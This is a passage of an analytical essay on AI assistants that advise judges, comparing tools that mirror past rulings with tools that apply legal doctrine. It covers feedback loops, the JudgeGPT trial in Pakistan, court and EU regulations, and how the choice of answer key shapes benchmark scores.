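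The hypothetical court's thirty-day limit has no exceptions, and an applicant missed it while in a coma. A judge thinks it 60 percent likely that she should apply the text and 40 percent likely that she should follow her colleagues, who admit such appeals. If the text should govern, admitting the appeal is a minor wrong (she rates it 2). If practice should govern, refusing it is a grave wrong (she rates it 10). Refusing has an expected wrong of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and admitting has one of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so she has reason to admit the appeal even though she thinks the text probably governs. An assistant with doctrine as its fixed objective would advise her to refuse every time. The calculation only illustrates the point, and it assumes that she can measure wrongs under rival theories on one scale, which philosophers dispute. But it gives a reason to let a judge see what each approach recommends.

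### Which facts would settle the late appeal

In the hospital applicant example, much of the disagreement depends on facts that a court could collect. The court would first need to know whether the gap between applicants with and without lawyers remains after accounting for the provision's three factors. In the first archive, the gap disappears once the documents are included, and both assistants give the same advice.

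If the gap remains, as in the second archive, the court would need to know whether the lawyers' clients had better reasons for being late. It could have staff rewrite the 500 documented applications in a uniform style, remove every sign of a lawyer, and ask judges from elsewhere to decide them. If these judges excused about 85 percent of both groups, the original gap would be mostly due to the lawyer's presence or presentation, not the strength of the reasons. Neither is a factor in the provision, so the case for applying doctrine would be strong. If they excused 90 percent of the applicants who had lawyers and 45 percent of those who didn't, the difference would lie in the applications themselves. The original judges would have been applying the provision, and a mirroring system that recorded the strength of each reason, not the lawyer, would give sound advice.

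The court could also ask its judges to explain the gap. They might say that appeals without a lawyer rarely succeed, and that allowing them to be filed late needlessly costs the other side money. A higher court could review that reason, and if it agreed, the practice would become part of doctrine. If no judge would defend the gap in a published judgment, it would be hard to call it practical wisdom.

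Two judges can agree on the facts of a late appeal and still weigh them differently, for example when the delay is ninety days, the reason is excellent and the harm is moderate. The provision doesn't set the weight of each factor, so a judge who wants to know how her colleagues have balanced them is not asking for their views to override the law.

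## How an assistant trained on past decisions could entrench them

Once judges use an assistant trained on past decisions, their new decisions become training data for its next version. If its advice influenced those decisions, the assistant is partly learning from its own output. This can entrench past practice, keeping it in place after judges would otherwise have abandoned it. Pasquale and Cashwell warned of this in their critique of the 2016 study of the European Court of Human Rights. They expected predictive software to influence courts as well as describe them, and feared that machine learning "may simply replay regrettable aspects of the past into the future".

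### The loop in numbers

Suppose, in a hypothetical court, that applicants without lawyers have won 30 percent of their late appeals. The judges have since come to think this too harsh, and would grant 50 percent if they decided every case afresh. The court then adopts an assistant that mirrors past decisions. Judges follow its advice in 80 percent of cases and decide the rest themselves.

Much depends on the form of the advice. One version of the assistant recommends granting appeals as often as the court used to, which is 30 percent of the time. The new rate is then

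0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%

The rate moves towards 50 percent, but slowly. If engineers retrain the assistant after each round on that round's decisions alone, each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap. Engineers usually want more data than that, so they may keep the old decisions in the training set, which slows the change further.

Another version gives only the likelier result, as the classifiers of 2016 did. Since most of these applicants used to lose, it advises refusal every time:

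0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 50% = 10%

The applicants now do worse than before the court had the assistant, even though the judges have become more lenient. The table shows all three cases over five rounds, assuming each round has as many decisions as the original archive.

| Share of appeals granted | Past rate, trained on latest round | Past rate, trained on all rounds | Likelier result only |
|---|---|---|---|
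| Before the assistant | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Round 1 | 34% | 34% | 10% |
| Round 2 | 37.2% | 35.6% | 10% |
| Round 3 | 39.8% | 36.6% | 10% |
| Round 4 | 41.8% | 37.2% | 10% |
| Round 5 | 43.4% | 37.7% | 10% |

Retraining never corrects the version in the last column. Even if the judges came to believe that all of these applicants should win, they would grant only the 20 percent of appeals they decided for themselves, and the assistant would still advise refusal. The same is true whenever judges follow the assistant in more than half of cases.

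The court might not notice, because the assistant would seem to be improving. Its advice to refuse matched 70 percent of the old decisions but would match 90 percent of the new ones.

The assistant in the example is cruder than a real one, which would consider other facts and advise granting the strongest appeals. The result also depends heavily on how much judges rely on the advice. If they followed the example's assistant in only 20 percent of cases, the rate would rise from 30 to 40 percent, halfway to the rate they now think right.

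### How advice reaches a judge

Software can affect a case before a judge opens the file. Aletras and colleagues suggested that a model like theirs could help the European Court of Human Rights deal first with applications that probably reveal a violation. Pasquale and Cashwell objected that such a system might put cases about sons ahead of cases about daughters, because "son" was one of the words in the most predictive topic for Article 8. The order doesn't bind the judge, but it can leave an applicant waiting for years.

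Forecasts can also keep cases out of court. If lawyers learn that judges nearly always refuse a certain class of applicant, they may stop taking those clients, including the ones with good cases. Pasquale and Cashwell point out that this would spread a court's bias to people outside it. The training data would also lack the cases most likely to correct the assistant, because nobody would have brought them.

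Research tools affect what a judge reads. She can still study the reasons in each case and look for other cases, so a search result probably has less influence than a recommendation. But software that shows her ten similar cases, all of which ended in refusal, comes close to recommending refusal.

A draft judgment probably has more influence, since a judge who rejects it has to write another. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, warn that seeing any single answer, even a random one, can anchor a person's thinking. They cite the war crimes experiment, in which judges who had seen a longer example sentence tended to impose longer sentences. An ordinary chat window worsens the problem by showing one answer and hiding the others the same question could have produced. Nielsen and her colleagues recommend software that shows several answers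 side by side, so that a judge can see where they differ.

A deviation warning tells a judge that her decision departs from the usual result. It comes after she has made up her mind, so it can't anchor her first view, but it puts pressure only on unusual decisions. Suppose that judges in the invented court decide every appeal themselves, grant half, and see a warning whenever they depart from the likelier result, which is always refusal. Every decision to grant will trigger a warning, and no refusal will, however mistaken it is. If judges change their minds after one warning in five, the share granted falls from 50 to 40 percent.

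A warning based on the case file would not have this slant. *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives the example of a system that compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft seems not to address. Whether the judge meant to grant or refuse a late appeal, the system could point out that the draft never mentions the hospital certificate.

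### What judges do with the tools

These comparisons between kinds of output are reasoned guesses about how judges will respond. Direct evidence on how judges rely on AI assistants is more limited, and little of it concerns assistants that mirror precedent.

Nielsen and colleagues cite a study by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, who observed how judges at a court in Shenzhen, China, used language models. The judges decided on an outcome and then asked the model to justify it. Used this way, the past decisions the model was trained on have little chance to influence the result. The model could instead entrench the judge's first impression, because its arguments always support what she has already decided. Liu and Li thought that judges could easily overlook errors that agreed with their own view.

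Other research has compared judges with risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Victoria Angelova and her co-authors found that only about 10 percent of judges outperformed such a tool. This is a reason for most judges to take a good risk score seriously, but not a reason to defer to an assistant that mirrors past decisions, because that assistant can correctly predict a mistaken decision.

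Nielsen and colleagues also suspect that judges will consult language models mostly in hard cases. Judge Newsom, for example, turned to them after thinking for "hours and hours (and hours)" about whether installing a trampoline was landscaping. An unsure judge may rely on the model more in these cases, where it is also more likely to fail. They have not tested this hypothesis. If it is right, an average rate of reliance across all cases will understate the assistant's influence on hard cases, which are also the most likely to become precedents.

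### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The largest experiment on judges' use of AI took place in Pakistan's trial courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judicial academy to build an assistant called JudgeGPT, and randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. 1,197 judges received the assistant and a course on using it, 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 received only the general course.

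JudgeGPT, which was not trained to predict how trial judges decide, is closer to an assistant that applies doctrine than to one that mirrors past decisions. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searches 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes for the ten passages that best match the judge's keywords, then adds them to the prompt. Hidden instructions direct the model to answer from current Pakistani law and the cases supplied, and to cite no other cases.

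The collection also makes a feedback loop less likely. It includes decisions of the Supreme Court and two High Courts, which bind or strongly guide the trial courts. Pakistan does not systematically digitise trial judgments, so most of what the judges wrote with JudgeGPT's help would not enter the collection.

Judges used the assistant much more after targeted training. Those who took the targeted course logged in about 56 more times than the control group and sent about 212 more prompts. Those who had the assistant but took only the general course logged in about ten more times than the control group and sent 25 more prompts. A court that buys an assistant can't assume its judges will rely on it much.

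Courts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. In a district with median exposure, where about 20 percent of judges had received the assistant and the targeted course early, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent of the average district's total. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise and may have fallen slightly.

These figures compare districts, because the court records do not identify individual judges. They also run only to the end of 2024, before the control group took its course, so they cannot separate the effect of the assistant from that of the training.

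Mehmood and colleagues also looked for changes in the judgments, using about 4,000 opinions that judges submitted as part of their courses. A language model compared opinions the same judge wrote before and after. It chose the later ones about 59 percent of the time for judges with the assistant and the targeted course, and 42 percent of the time for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who compared a sample of the opinions agreed with the model's choices 70.6 percent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests the model wasn't just favouring text that another model helped to write. The researchers found little sign that the assistant had introduced bias about gender or religion into the judges' language.

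The chat logs are the best evidence of judges' reliance on the model. Nearly 60 percent of prompts asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided the answer and wanted help wording it. In another fifth, judges delegated part of the decision, for example by asking what the right result was or requesting an order with little guidance. The targeted course led judges to use the model more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where it was more likely to invent something.

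That last fifth is a share of prompts, not decisions, so it does not correspond to the 80 percent in the invented court. A judge may ask for a result and then reject it. The researchers also did not test whether rulings moved closer to past practice, or whether judges in different courts began to decide cases alike.

The steady appeal rate is weak evidence on this point. If an assistant entrenches a practice that the appeal judges share, a party who loses because of that practice has little reason to appeal. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet examine how often higher courts reversed the decisions, because such appeals take years.

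### What courts and governments allow

Quebec's courts have some of the stricter guidelines on judges' use of generative AI. In August 2026 the chief judges of the Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts signed joint guidelines, published as the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. Their non-binding recommendations advise judges against using generative AI to reason about the law, assess evidence, weigh the relevant factors, determine the outcome or write the reasons.

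Both designs cross that line, because a mirroring assistant built on a language model would point the judge towards an outcome and a doctrine-applying one would supply legal reasoning. A judge may still use generative AI to find information in a specified document, or to summarise testimony without choosing what matters. The guidelines distinguish "descriptive" selection, which reports what someone said and when, from "normative" selection, which picks out what is relevant or credible. Only the judge may make normative selections.

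An optional checklist at the end of the guidelines addresses anchoring by having judges ask themselves whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of that analysis. They should also be able to reject any suggestion without giving a reason. A system that made judges explain why they rejected a suggestion would be hard to reconcile with that.

But the guidelines cover only generative AI. A classifier like the one from 2016, which only labels cases "violation" or "no violation", seems to fall outside them, although it would be hard to reconcile with their statement that judging is an exclusively human act.

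Recent incidents help explain the caution. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), La Presse reported in March that a Quebec judgment cited nonexistent cases. The province's Superior Court also set aside a labour arbitrator's decision because the arbitrator had written the reasons with AI. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, reports that the court worried about invented references and thought AI's rigidity was inconsistent with exercising discretion. The concern about rigidity fits the experiments in which language models applied rules more strictly than people did.

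The same court had just finished testing AI with its own judges. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes how 22 volunteer judges used nine specialised assistants between December 2025 and March 2026. Several assistants answered questions about a single statute, such as the Civil Code, and evaluators checked whether they quoted the right article word for word. None of the assistants predicted case outcomes, and the project's rules barred them from influencing decisions.

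Judges mostly used the assistants to revise text, and 12 of the 19 who answered the final survey recommended a wider rollout. But the project had no control group and measured use, satisfaction and answer quality, so it can't show whether judges kept the assistants out of their decisions, as the rules required.

In England and Wales, the government announced in June 2026 that it would develop AI assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases. Its announcement, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, lists research and case analysis among the assistants' tasks. The government promises to test them in controlled settings before any use in court. Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court* reports that officials described the assistants as digital paralegals that would summarise documents and research precedents. Judges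 also plan to use a separate tool that identifies cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings.

The task of researching precedents suggests an assistant that applies doctrine, but "case analysis" could cover either design. In a burglary case, it could mean setting out the law on sentencing or reporting the sentences burglars usually get. The government's stated aims are productivity and shorter waits for victims. If the trials measure only those, an assistant that pulled sentences towards past practice could easily pass.

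The European Union allows both mirroring and doctrine-applying assistants but classes both as high-risk. Its AI Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies that label to systems meant to help judges with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and with applying the law to particular facts. The AI Act Service Desk's examples include a mirroring assistant, which suggests decisions in repetitive cases based on the outcomes of similar earlier ones, and a doctrine-applying assistant, which selects the relevant law and precedents for the facts of a case and suggests how they apply.

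The examples also show that a small change in function can change the classification. Software that only extracts the facts of a claim and groups it with similar claims could be exempt, but it becomes part of a high-risk system once other components use the groups to suggest a result. A program that sorts claims by type can be exempt too, unless it also recommends whether a claim is admissible. The high-risk rules do not cover ordinary search engines for case law or software that polishes the style of a finished judgment. Quebec's guidelines are stricter about style and advise judges not to give draft judgments to an AI tool even for correction, a use close to the one the Pakistani course encouraged.

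Article 15 of the Act also addresses feedback loops, requiring high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. It is less clear whether this covers an assistant that stays fixed between yearly retrainings, which is how the loop in the invented court arises. The high-risk rules for judicial AI will apply only from 2 December 2027, after a postponement described on the *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* page of AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

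Draft guidelines for courts from the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, state that the output of generative AI is never binding. This protects the judge's formal authority, but the judges in the invented court were already free to ignore the assistant. They followed it 80 percent of the time from habit, trust or lack of time, so declaring its advice optional would not have changed the result.

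### Precedent already preserves the past

Supporters of mirroring can reply that law is supposed to change slowly. Courts follow precedents partly so that people can rely on earlier decisions, and a shift from 30 to 34 percent may look like healthy caution. Judges who have just changed their minds could be wrong, and gradual change gives higher courts and the legislature time to respond.

Precedent, however, preserves much less of the past than a mirroring assistant does, because most decisions never become precedents. About 86 percent of US federal appeals court decisions in 2024 were unpublished, according to a figure cited by Nielsen and colleagues, and US courts generally do not treat such decisions as binding. A model trained on every outcome would give each unpublished decision as much weight as a landmark case.

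A losing party can also ask a higher court to overrule a bad precedent, but not the 30 percent rate in the invented court, because no one set that rate or gave a reason for it.

### One reading for every court

A doctrine-applying assistant can also entrench its own reading of the law. Suppose that 100 judges must each decide whether "the reason for the delay" includes a mistake by the applicant's lawyer, and each has a 10 percent chance of getting it wrong. If they work independently, about ten will misread the provision. If they all follow one assistant with the same chance of error, they will all reach the same reading, with a 10 percent chance that it is wrong.

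The expected number of mistakes is the same, but in the second situation the judges never disagree. Higher courts learn that a provision is unclear partly through conflicting decisions, so without them a wrong reading could last for years. If the assistant searches recent judgments for support, it will find a growing number that adopted its own reading, and these will look like independent agreement. A feedback loop can therefore arise even if the model wasn't trained to predict outcomes.

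Some evidence suggests this could happen. The language models that graded Thai bar exam answers overwhelmingly adopted one reading on points that had divided human examiners, but they were not advising courts. The JudgeGPT trial placed one assistant in many courts, so its researchers could later compare how those courts read disputed provisions. Their results so far concern speed, appeals and writing.

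Errors are at least easier to correct when every court uses the same assistant. Once a higher court rejects the assistant's reading of a law, engineers can change one rule or one set of instructions, and every court gets the new version at once. This works best if lawyers can look up the reading, as they can in Collenette and colleagues' tree for Article 6.

### Using the mirror outside the courtroom

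A court can also train a model on its past decisions without showing the output to judges who are deciding cases. Pasquale and Cashwell accept that such a model may reveal legally irrelevant details that correlate with winning or losing. They see a tension between this use and the commercial one, because an analyst who discovers a bias can sell the same model to lawyers or courts for choosing cases. They propose requiring anyone who uses predictive software in a lawsuit to disclose it to the judge and the other side.

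Decisions that judges make without the model also provide training data free of its influence. In the invented court, judges decided 20 percent of appeals for themselves, and those decisions reflect their current view that half of these applicants should win. If the court recorded which decisions these were, engineers could train the next version on them alone. A version that reproduced the rate in its data would then recommend granting 50 percent of appeals, and the old practice would no longer influence its recommendations.

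Judges probably ignore an assistant most often in unusual cases, so the decisions in which they ignore it may not represent the rest. A court could avoid this problem by withholding the advice in randomly chosen cases. The Pakistani trial suggests that this is feasible, since it randomised access among more than 1,500 working judges. A court could also preserve the archive from before it introduced the assistant, but the drop in accuracy on the European Court's later cases suggests that the archive would become a poorer guide each year.

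Quebec's checklist suggests that judges write down a provisional view before consulting an assistant. If judges did this, researchers could also compare those notes with the final decisions to measure how often the advice changed the result. However, the notes would be part of a judge's deliberations, which the same guidelines treat as secret, so a court would first have to decide who could read them.

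## How the choice changes what counts as a correct answer

To test an assistant, a court needs a set of cases with correct answers. Researchers usually treat the recorded outcomes of past cases as correct, because the records already exist and nobody has to pay experts to work out the answers. An assistant then scores well if it agrees with what the judges did, so anyone who tests this way has already chosen mirroring, perhaps without noticing.

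*Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study of criminal sentencing, reports a strong correlation between the sentences that language models predicted and those that courts imposed. If courts punish one group too harshly, a model can raise its correlation by doing the same. Sentences can also correlate without matching, since a model that predicted two years more than the court imposed in every case would still correlate perfectly.

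The car accident experiment used the opposite answer key, legal doctrine. If it had used the judges' own decisions instead, GPT-5's same answers would have scored about 52 percent rather than 100 percent.

### One hundred cases and two keys

Suppose a court tests two assistants on 100 cases with two possible outcomes each, such as admitting or refusing a late appeal. In 80 cases, the judges did what doctrine requires. In the other 20, the divergence cases, they did not. Each assistant makes 5 mistakes in the first 80 cases and is correct by its own standard in 15 of the 20 divergence cases.

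| | Mirroring assistant | Doctrine-applying assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the 80 shared cases | 75 | 75 |
| Follows the court in the 20 divergence cases | 15 | 5 |
| Follows doctrine in the 20 divergence cases | 5 | 15 |
| Score against outcomes | 90% | 80% |
| Score against doctrine | 80% | 90% |

The assistants are equally good at what their builders designed them to do, so the choice of answer key determines which one scores higher. Even an assistant that applied doctrine flawlessly would score only 80 percent against outcomes. A mirroring assistant that made twice as many mistakes in the shared cases as the one in the table would still score higher, at 85 percent.

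A single total also hides how an assistant reached it. An assistant could score 90 percent against outcomes by getting all 80 shared cases right and, in effect, tossing a coin in the other 20. Another could make 10 mistakes in the shared cases and copy the court in every divergence case. They would advise very differently on the applicant from the hospital, and a court can tell them apart only by looking at the 20 cases separately. If it has both totals, it can also work backwards:

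score against outcomes − score against doctrine = 2c − d

Here the scores are numbers of cases, d is the number of divergence cases, and c is the number of those in which the assistant followed the court. For the mirroring assistant, 90 − 80 = 2 × 15 − 20.

To find the 20 cases, someone has to work out what doctrine requires in all 100, which takes the most work. Some cases will belong in neither group because doctrine leaves the answer open, as it does for the appeal that was ninety days late. Testers should report these separately too, because counting them as divergence cases would treat a judge's legitimate discretion as a departure from the law.

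The choice of answer key matters less in a field with few divergence cases. If only 2 cases in 100 diverged, the two scores could differ by at most two points, and outcomes would be an easy and fairly good substitute for doctrine. But those two cases might be the only ones in the sample that involved applicants without lawyers.

### Testing a mirroring assistant

A mirroring assistant makes forecasts, so it should be tested like any other forecaster. Its inputs should date from before the decision, and the test cases should be later than all of its training cases. Medvedeva and McBride found that most prediction papers use unsuitable inputs. They also recommend testing a system on the documents its intended user would have. A law firm's tool might be tested on the firm's written submissions, while a judge's tool should be tested on the papers that reach the judge.

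Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model on the US Supreme Court terms that began in 2010 through 2023, then tested its predictions on the term that began in October 2024. The inputs came from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript, all available before the Court ruled. Stiglitz left out the decision date because a divided Court may take longer, so the delay would reveal part of the answer.

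The model learns from how often each justice questions each side and how hostile the questions are. These inputs suit an outsider better than a justice, because a justice who consulted the model would partly be getting her own first impressions back as a forecast.

Comparing a model with a simple baseline shows how much of its score reflects skill. Stiglitz's model predicted 82 percent of the 56 test cases correctly. The Court reverses far more often than it affirms, so always predicting reversal would have been right 73 percent of the time, or in five fewer cases. The model identified only seven of the 15 cases in which the Court affirmed.

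Predictions based only on the justices' ideology are another useful baseline for this court. Stillwell and Harrington tested four language models on every case argued in the following term, according to the abstract on beSpacific. The models predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically charged cases that the Court later resolved on narrow, technical grounds. A forecaster who knew only each justice's politics might have made the same mistake.

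A judge also needs to know how far to trust each forecast. An assistant is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, judges refuse about 70 of every 100 appeals to which a calibrated assistant gives a 70 percent chance of refusal. Stiglitz sorted the model's forecasts of individual votes into ten bands and compared the predicted probabilities in each band with how often the justices voted to reverse. The average gap was about six percentage points.

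Calibration is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it without distinguishing one case from another. Judges excused 500 of the 1,000 applicants in the second archive of late appeals, so an assistant that gave everyone a 50 percent chance would be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

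Here p is the predicted probability of an event, and y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Stiglitz's model scored 0.17 on votes, compared with 0.35 for a forecaster who was always certain of reversal. That baseline is easy to beat because false certainty raises the score sharply. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65 percent chance of reversal, the actual share that term, would have scored 0.23, much closer to the model's score.

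Testers should report all these results by group. The assistant that gives everyone 50 percent produces an estimate 18 points too low for applicants with lawyers, whom judges excused 68 percent of the time, and 18 points too high for those without. Accuracy can also vary by type of case. Stiglitz's model was right in 11 of 12 cases on judicial power but only six of ten on criminal procedure. These samples are small, but a judge with a criminal procedure case should not rely on the overall accuracy of 82 percent.

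None of these tests can show that the practice is sound. An assistant that gave applicants with lawyers a 68 percent chance and the others 32 percent would be calibrated for both groups and would reproduce the gap exactly, which counts as success for a mirroring assistant.

### Answers that experts agree on

Lawyers have to write the answer key for an assistant that applies doctrine, preferably without knowing what the court decided. They will sometimes disagree. If three of five lawyers would admit an appeal, a key that records only "admit" hides the disagreement and marks an assistant wrong for agreeing with the other two. Testers should publish the split and score the unanimous questions separately.

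*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) measured such disagreement. Sixteen US contract law professors wrote answers to 40 questions that students might ask. They also labelled the questions, for instance by whether each had a clear answer or depended on a vague standard. The professors then compared anonymous pairs of answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. They preferred a language model's answer to a colleague's about 75 percent of the time.

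When two professors judged the same pair of answers, they agreed about 77 percent of the time on policy questions and 65 percent on hypotheticals, which ask how the law applies to a short set of facts. Hypotheticals are the question type closest to a judge's work. The researchers conclude that the professors shared a professional standard beyond their common preference for the models. For hypotheticals, the evidence of this looks weak. Professors chose Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer 74 percent of the time on average, and two professors choosing independently at that rate would agree 62 percent of the time (0.74² + 0.26²).

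The answer an expert prefers also may not be the correct one. The professors were choosing an explanation for a first-year student, and they tended to prefer longer answers, although style explained only part of the models' advantage. A court that used this method should ask its experts whether each answer is legally right before asking which they prefer.

### Pairs of cases that differ in one fact

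Testers can avoid some of these disagreements by changing one fact in a case and asking whether the answer should change. Lawyers who disagree about admitting a late appeal can still agree that it shouldn't matter whether the applicant has a lawyer.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, built a test for criminal law from such pairs. Some edits change only things that should not affect the result, such as the defendant's wealth, details of the defence lawyer or the order of the facts. Others change something decisive, such as whether the defendant acted intentionally or in self-defence. The test has a measure for each kind of edit:

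invariance = share of irrelevant edits after which the answer stays the same

change alignment = share of relevant edits after which the answer changes

An assistant that refused every late appeal would score 100 percent on invariance and zero on change alignment, so a court needs both figures. Change alignment also counts a change from one wrong offence to another as a success. Chen and colleagues therefore separately check whether the model chose the right statute.

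Standards complicate these tests. If the hospital certificate covered three days of the delay instead of most of it, the applicant's reason would be weaker, but a judge might still admit the appeal. Testers could give the assistant a series of cases with steadily weaker reasons and check that it never becomes more favourable to the applicant as the reasons weaken.

A test for the influence of irrelevant factors should look for differences in both directions. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* examines 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six language models and finds that heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. A test that looked only for harsher treatment of the minority would have missed this gap. It was concentrated in scenarios that made sexual orientation prominent, and changing the prompt reduced it but did not remove it.

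The largest of these tests of relevant changes, *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), has 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. Each pair contains a case whose facts establish the charge and a version with one decisive condition changed so that they no longer do. No court has ruled on the altered case, so its correct answer can come only from doctrine. Some of the answers may be wrong, because automated checks did much of the quality control and criminal-law annotators inspected only a selection.

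Models sometimes kept the guilty verdict after its legal basis was removed. Wang and colleagues measure this with the false-guilty rate, the share of altered cases in which the model still finds the charge established. They also report the false-non-guilty rate, the share of original cases in which the model wrongly finds the charge not established.

A made-up example shows why a court should ask for both error rates. A model makes 40 false-guilty errors and 5 false-non-guilty errors on 100 pairs of cases. Its developers make it more lenient, and the figures become 20 and 25. They could truthfully advertise that they had halved the false-guilty rate, although the model still makes 45 errors. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they adjusted models internally, because adjustments strong enough to correct a wrong guilty verdict also tended to weaken the correct guilty verdict in the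 paired case.

A model might also learn that short descriptions usually contain too little evidence, and then reject a charge because the text is short. To prevent this, the researchers included some shortened cases in which the remaining evidence was still sufficient.

Pairs can also test an assistant's rationale. A model can score well without reasoning well, as Valvoda and Cotterell found when they compared models' F1 scores with their use of precedent. The reasons a language model states may also not be what produced its answer, a problem Posner raised in the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School. If an assistant cites the hospital certificate as its reason for admitting an appeal, testers can remove the certificate and see whether the advice changes. Lawyers still have to check that the reason is legally sound, because an assistant can consistently rely on a bad one.

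### A court's judgment between two failures

An assistant can fail by applying a rule too rigidly or by departing from the law without good grounds, and an ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish these failures. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure both, using 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One sets out the court's recorded decision, one applies the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one rests on unsupported legal grounds.

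A model receives the evidence, the relevant statutes and some comparable precedents, then gives the charge, the type of outcome, the sentence and its reasons. The benchmark places its answer with whichever of the three judgments is closest by this measure:

distance = λ₁ × (1 if the type of outcome differs, otherwise 0) + λ₂ × scaled difference in sentence

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much each part counts. The table gives the results for the 128 evaluation cases.

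| Model | Closest to recorded judgment | Closest to rigid judgment | Closest to ungrounded judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

When the four commercial models missed, they were usually too rigid, which fits the formalism that other experiments found. They missed so rarely, though, that the pattern is uncertain for some of them. Gemini's 12 misses split seven to five, which could easily be chance. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, more often had outcomes closest to the ungrounded judgment.

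JusticeAxis treats the court's decision as the right balance between rigidity and discretion in every case. Suppose a court ignored a mitigating circumstance that the statute told it to consider. An assistant that considered the circumstance could produce a judgment closest to the "ungrounded" one and be marked as a failure. The benchmark therefore tests mirroring, though its breakdown of the mismatches is unusually informative. It could also test doctrine if lawyers who hadn't seen the court's decision wrote a fourth judgment, using whatever discretion the law allows. Any case where that judgment differed from the court's would be a candidate divergence case.

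The distance also leaves out the charge and the reasoning. GPT-5.6 named the right charge in 114 cases but came closest to the recorded judgment in 120, so it named the wrong charge in at least six of those 120. Ranking 14 systems by closeness to the recorded judgment gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the charge (correlation 0.98). Breaking down the results can help a court see how a system fails, but it adds little to the ranking.

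Tu and colleagues also built an assistant that combines the two designs. Software agents first establish each element of the offence, and another agent then applies the statute using notes on what courts have done in comparable circumstances. With Qwen3.8-27B, this raised the number of answers closest to the recorded judgment from 70 to 109. Without the notes, the figure was 105. Careful application of the law seems to account for much of the improvement even when answers are scored against recorded judgments, as one would expect if both designs give the same answer in most cases.

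### The judges' average

The answer key for a system that mirrors judges can come from a survey of judges as well as from archives of past rulings. For *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon asked 123 retired judges to sentence the defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence, and gave the same cases to GPT, Gemini and Claude models. Because nobody knows the correct sentence, they measured accuracy by distance from the judges' average. Every model was closer to that average than the judges themselves were, and the researchers suggest that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

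Much of this result comes from using the judges' average as the answer key. Suppose five judges impose sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years in the same case. Their average is 8 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always imposes 10 years differs from it by only 2, so it counts as more accurate than the judges, even though it is always harsher than their average.

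The researchers call the average a conservative benchmark and argue that a model which beats the judges by this standard is closer than they are to any plausible correct sentence. But in the same example, if the correct sentence were 6 years, the model would be wrong by 4 years and the judges by 2.8 on average.

Averaging judges' sentences cancels out random differences between them, which a single recorded sentence can't do, but it keeps any error they share, such as a common overreaction to a certain kind of defendant. Using the average as the correct answer also counts every difference between judges as error, when the law may allow a range of sentences. The study gives better evidence of the models' consistency, since their sentences varied much less than the judges' did.

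### Questions with no single right answer

Katz and Zamir propose a way to evaluate models when nobody can show that one answer is correct. Their experiments on law and justice compared how models and people responded to many versions of a case. Testers can then see whether a stronger claim of hardship ever changes a model's decision, without first deciding how strong the claim has to be. On a research page at Bar-Ilan University, Katz proposes judging AI in such cases on five dimensions: accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness.

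This approach assumes that a question can have several acceptable answers and that a system can still handle it well or badly. It suits the ninety-day delay better than any answer key with a single correct answer would. But when Katz and Zamir describe models as rigid, they are comparing them with people. If the target becomes the balance people strike between law and justice, a model again scores well by mirroring, this time by mirroring how people weigh considerations. Someone must also choose whether to compare the model with judges, other lawyers or laypeople.

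The five dimensions can conflict. For example, an assistant that refuses every late appeal is consistent but insensitive. Accuracy is hard to define when there is no single right answer, but it could mean staying within the range of results that doctrine allows. Experts would have to set that range. Persuasiveness is the dimension most open to abuse, because a well-written argument for a wrong result may persuade a busy judge. If an assistant can argue equally well for either side, a court would do better to treat its persuasiveness as a risk.

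### What a buyer should demand

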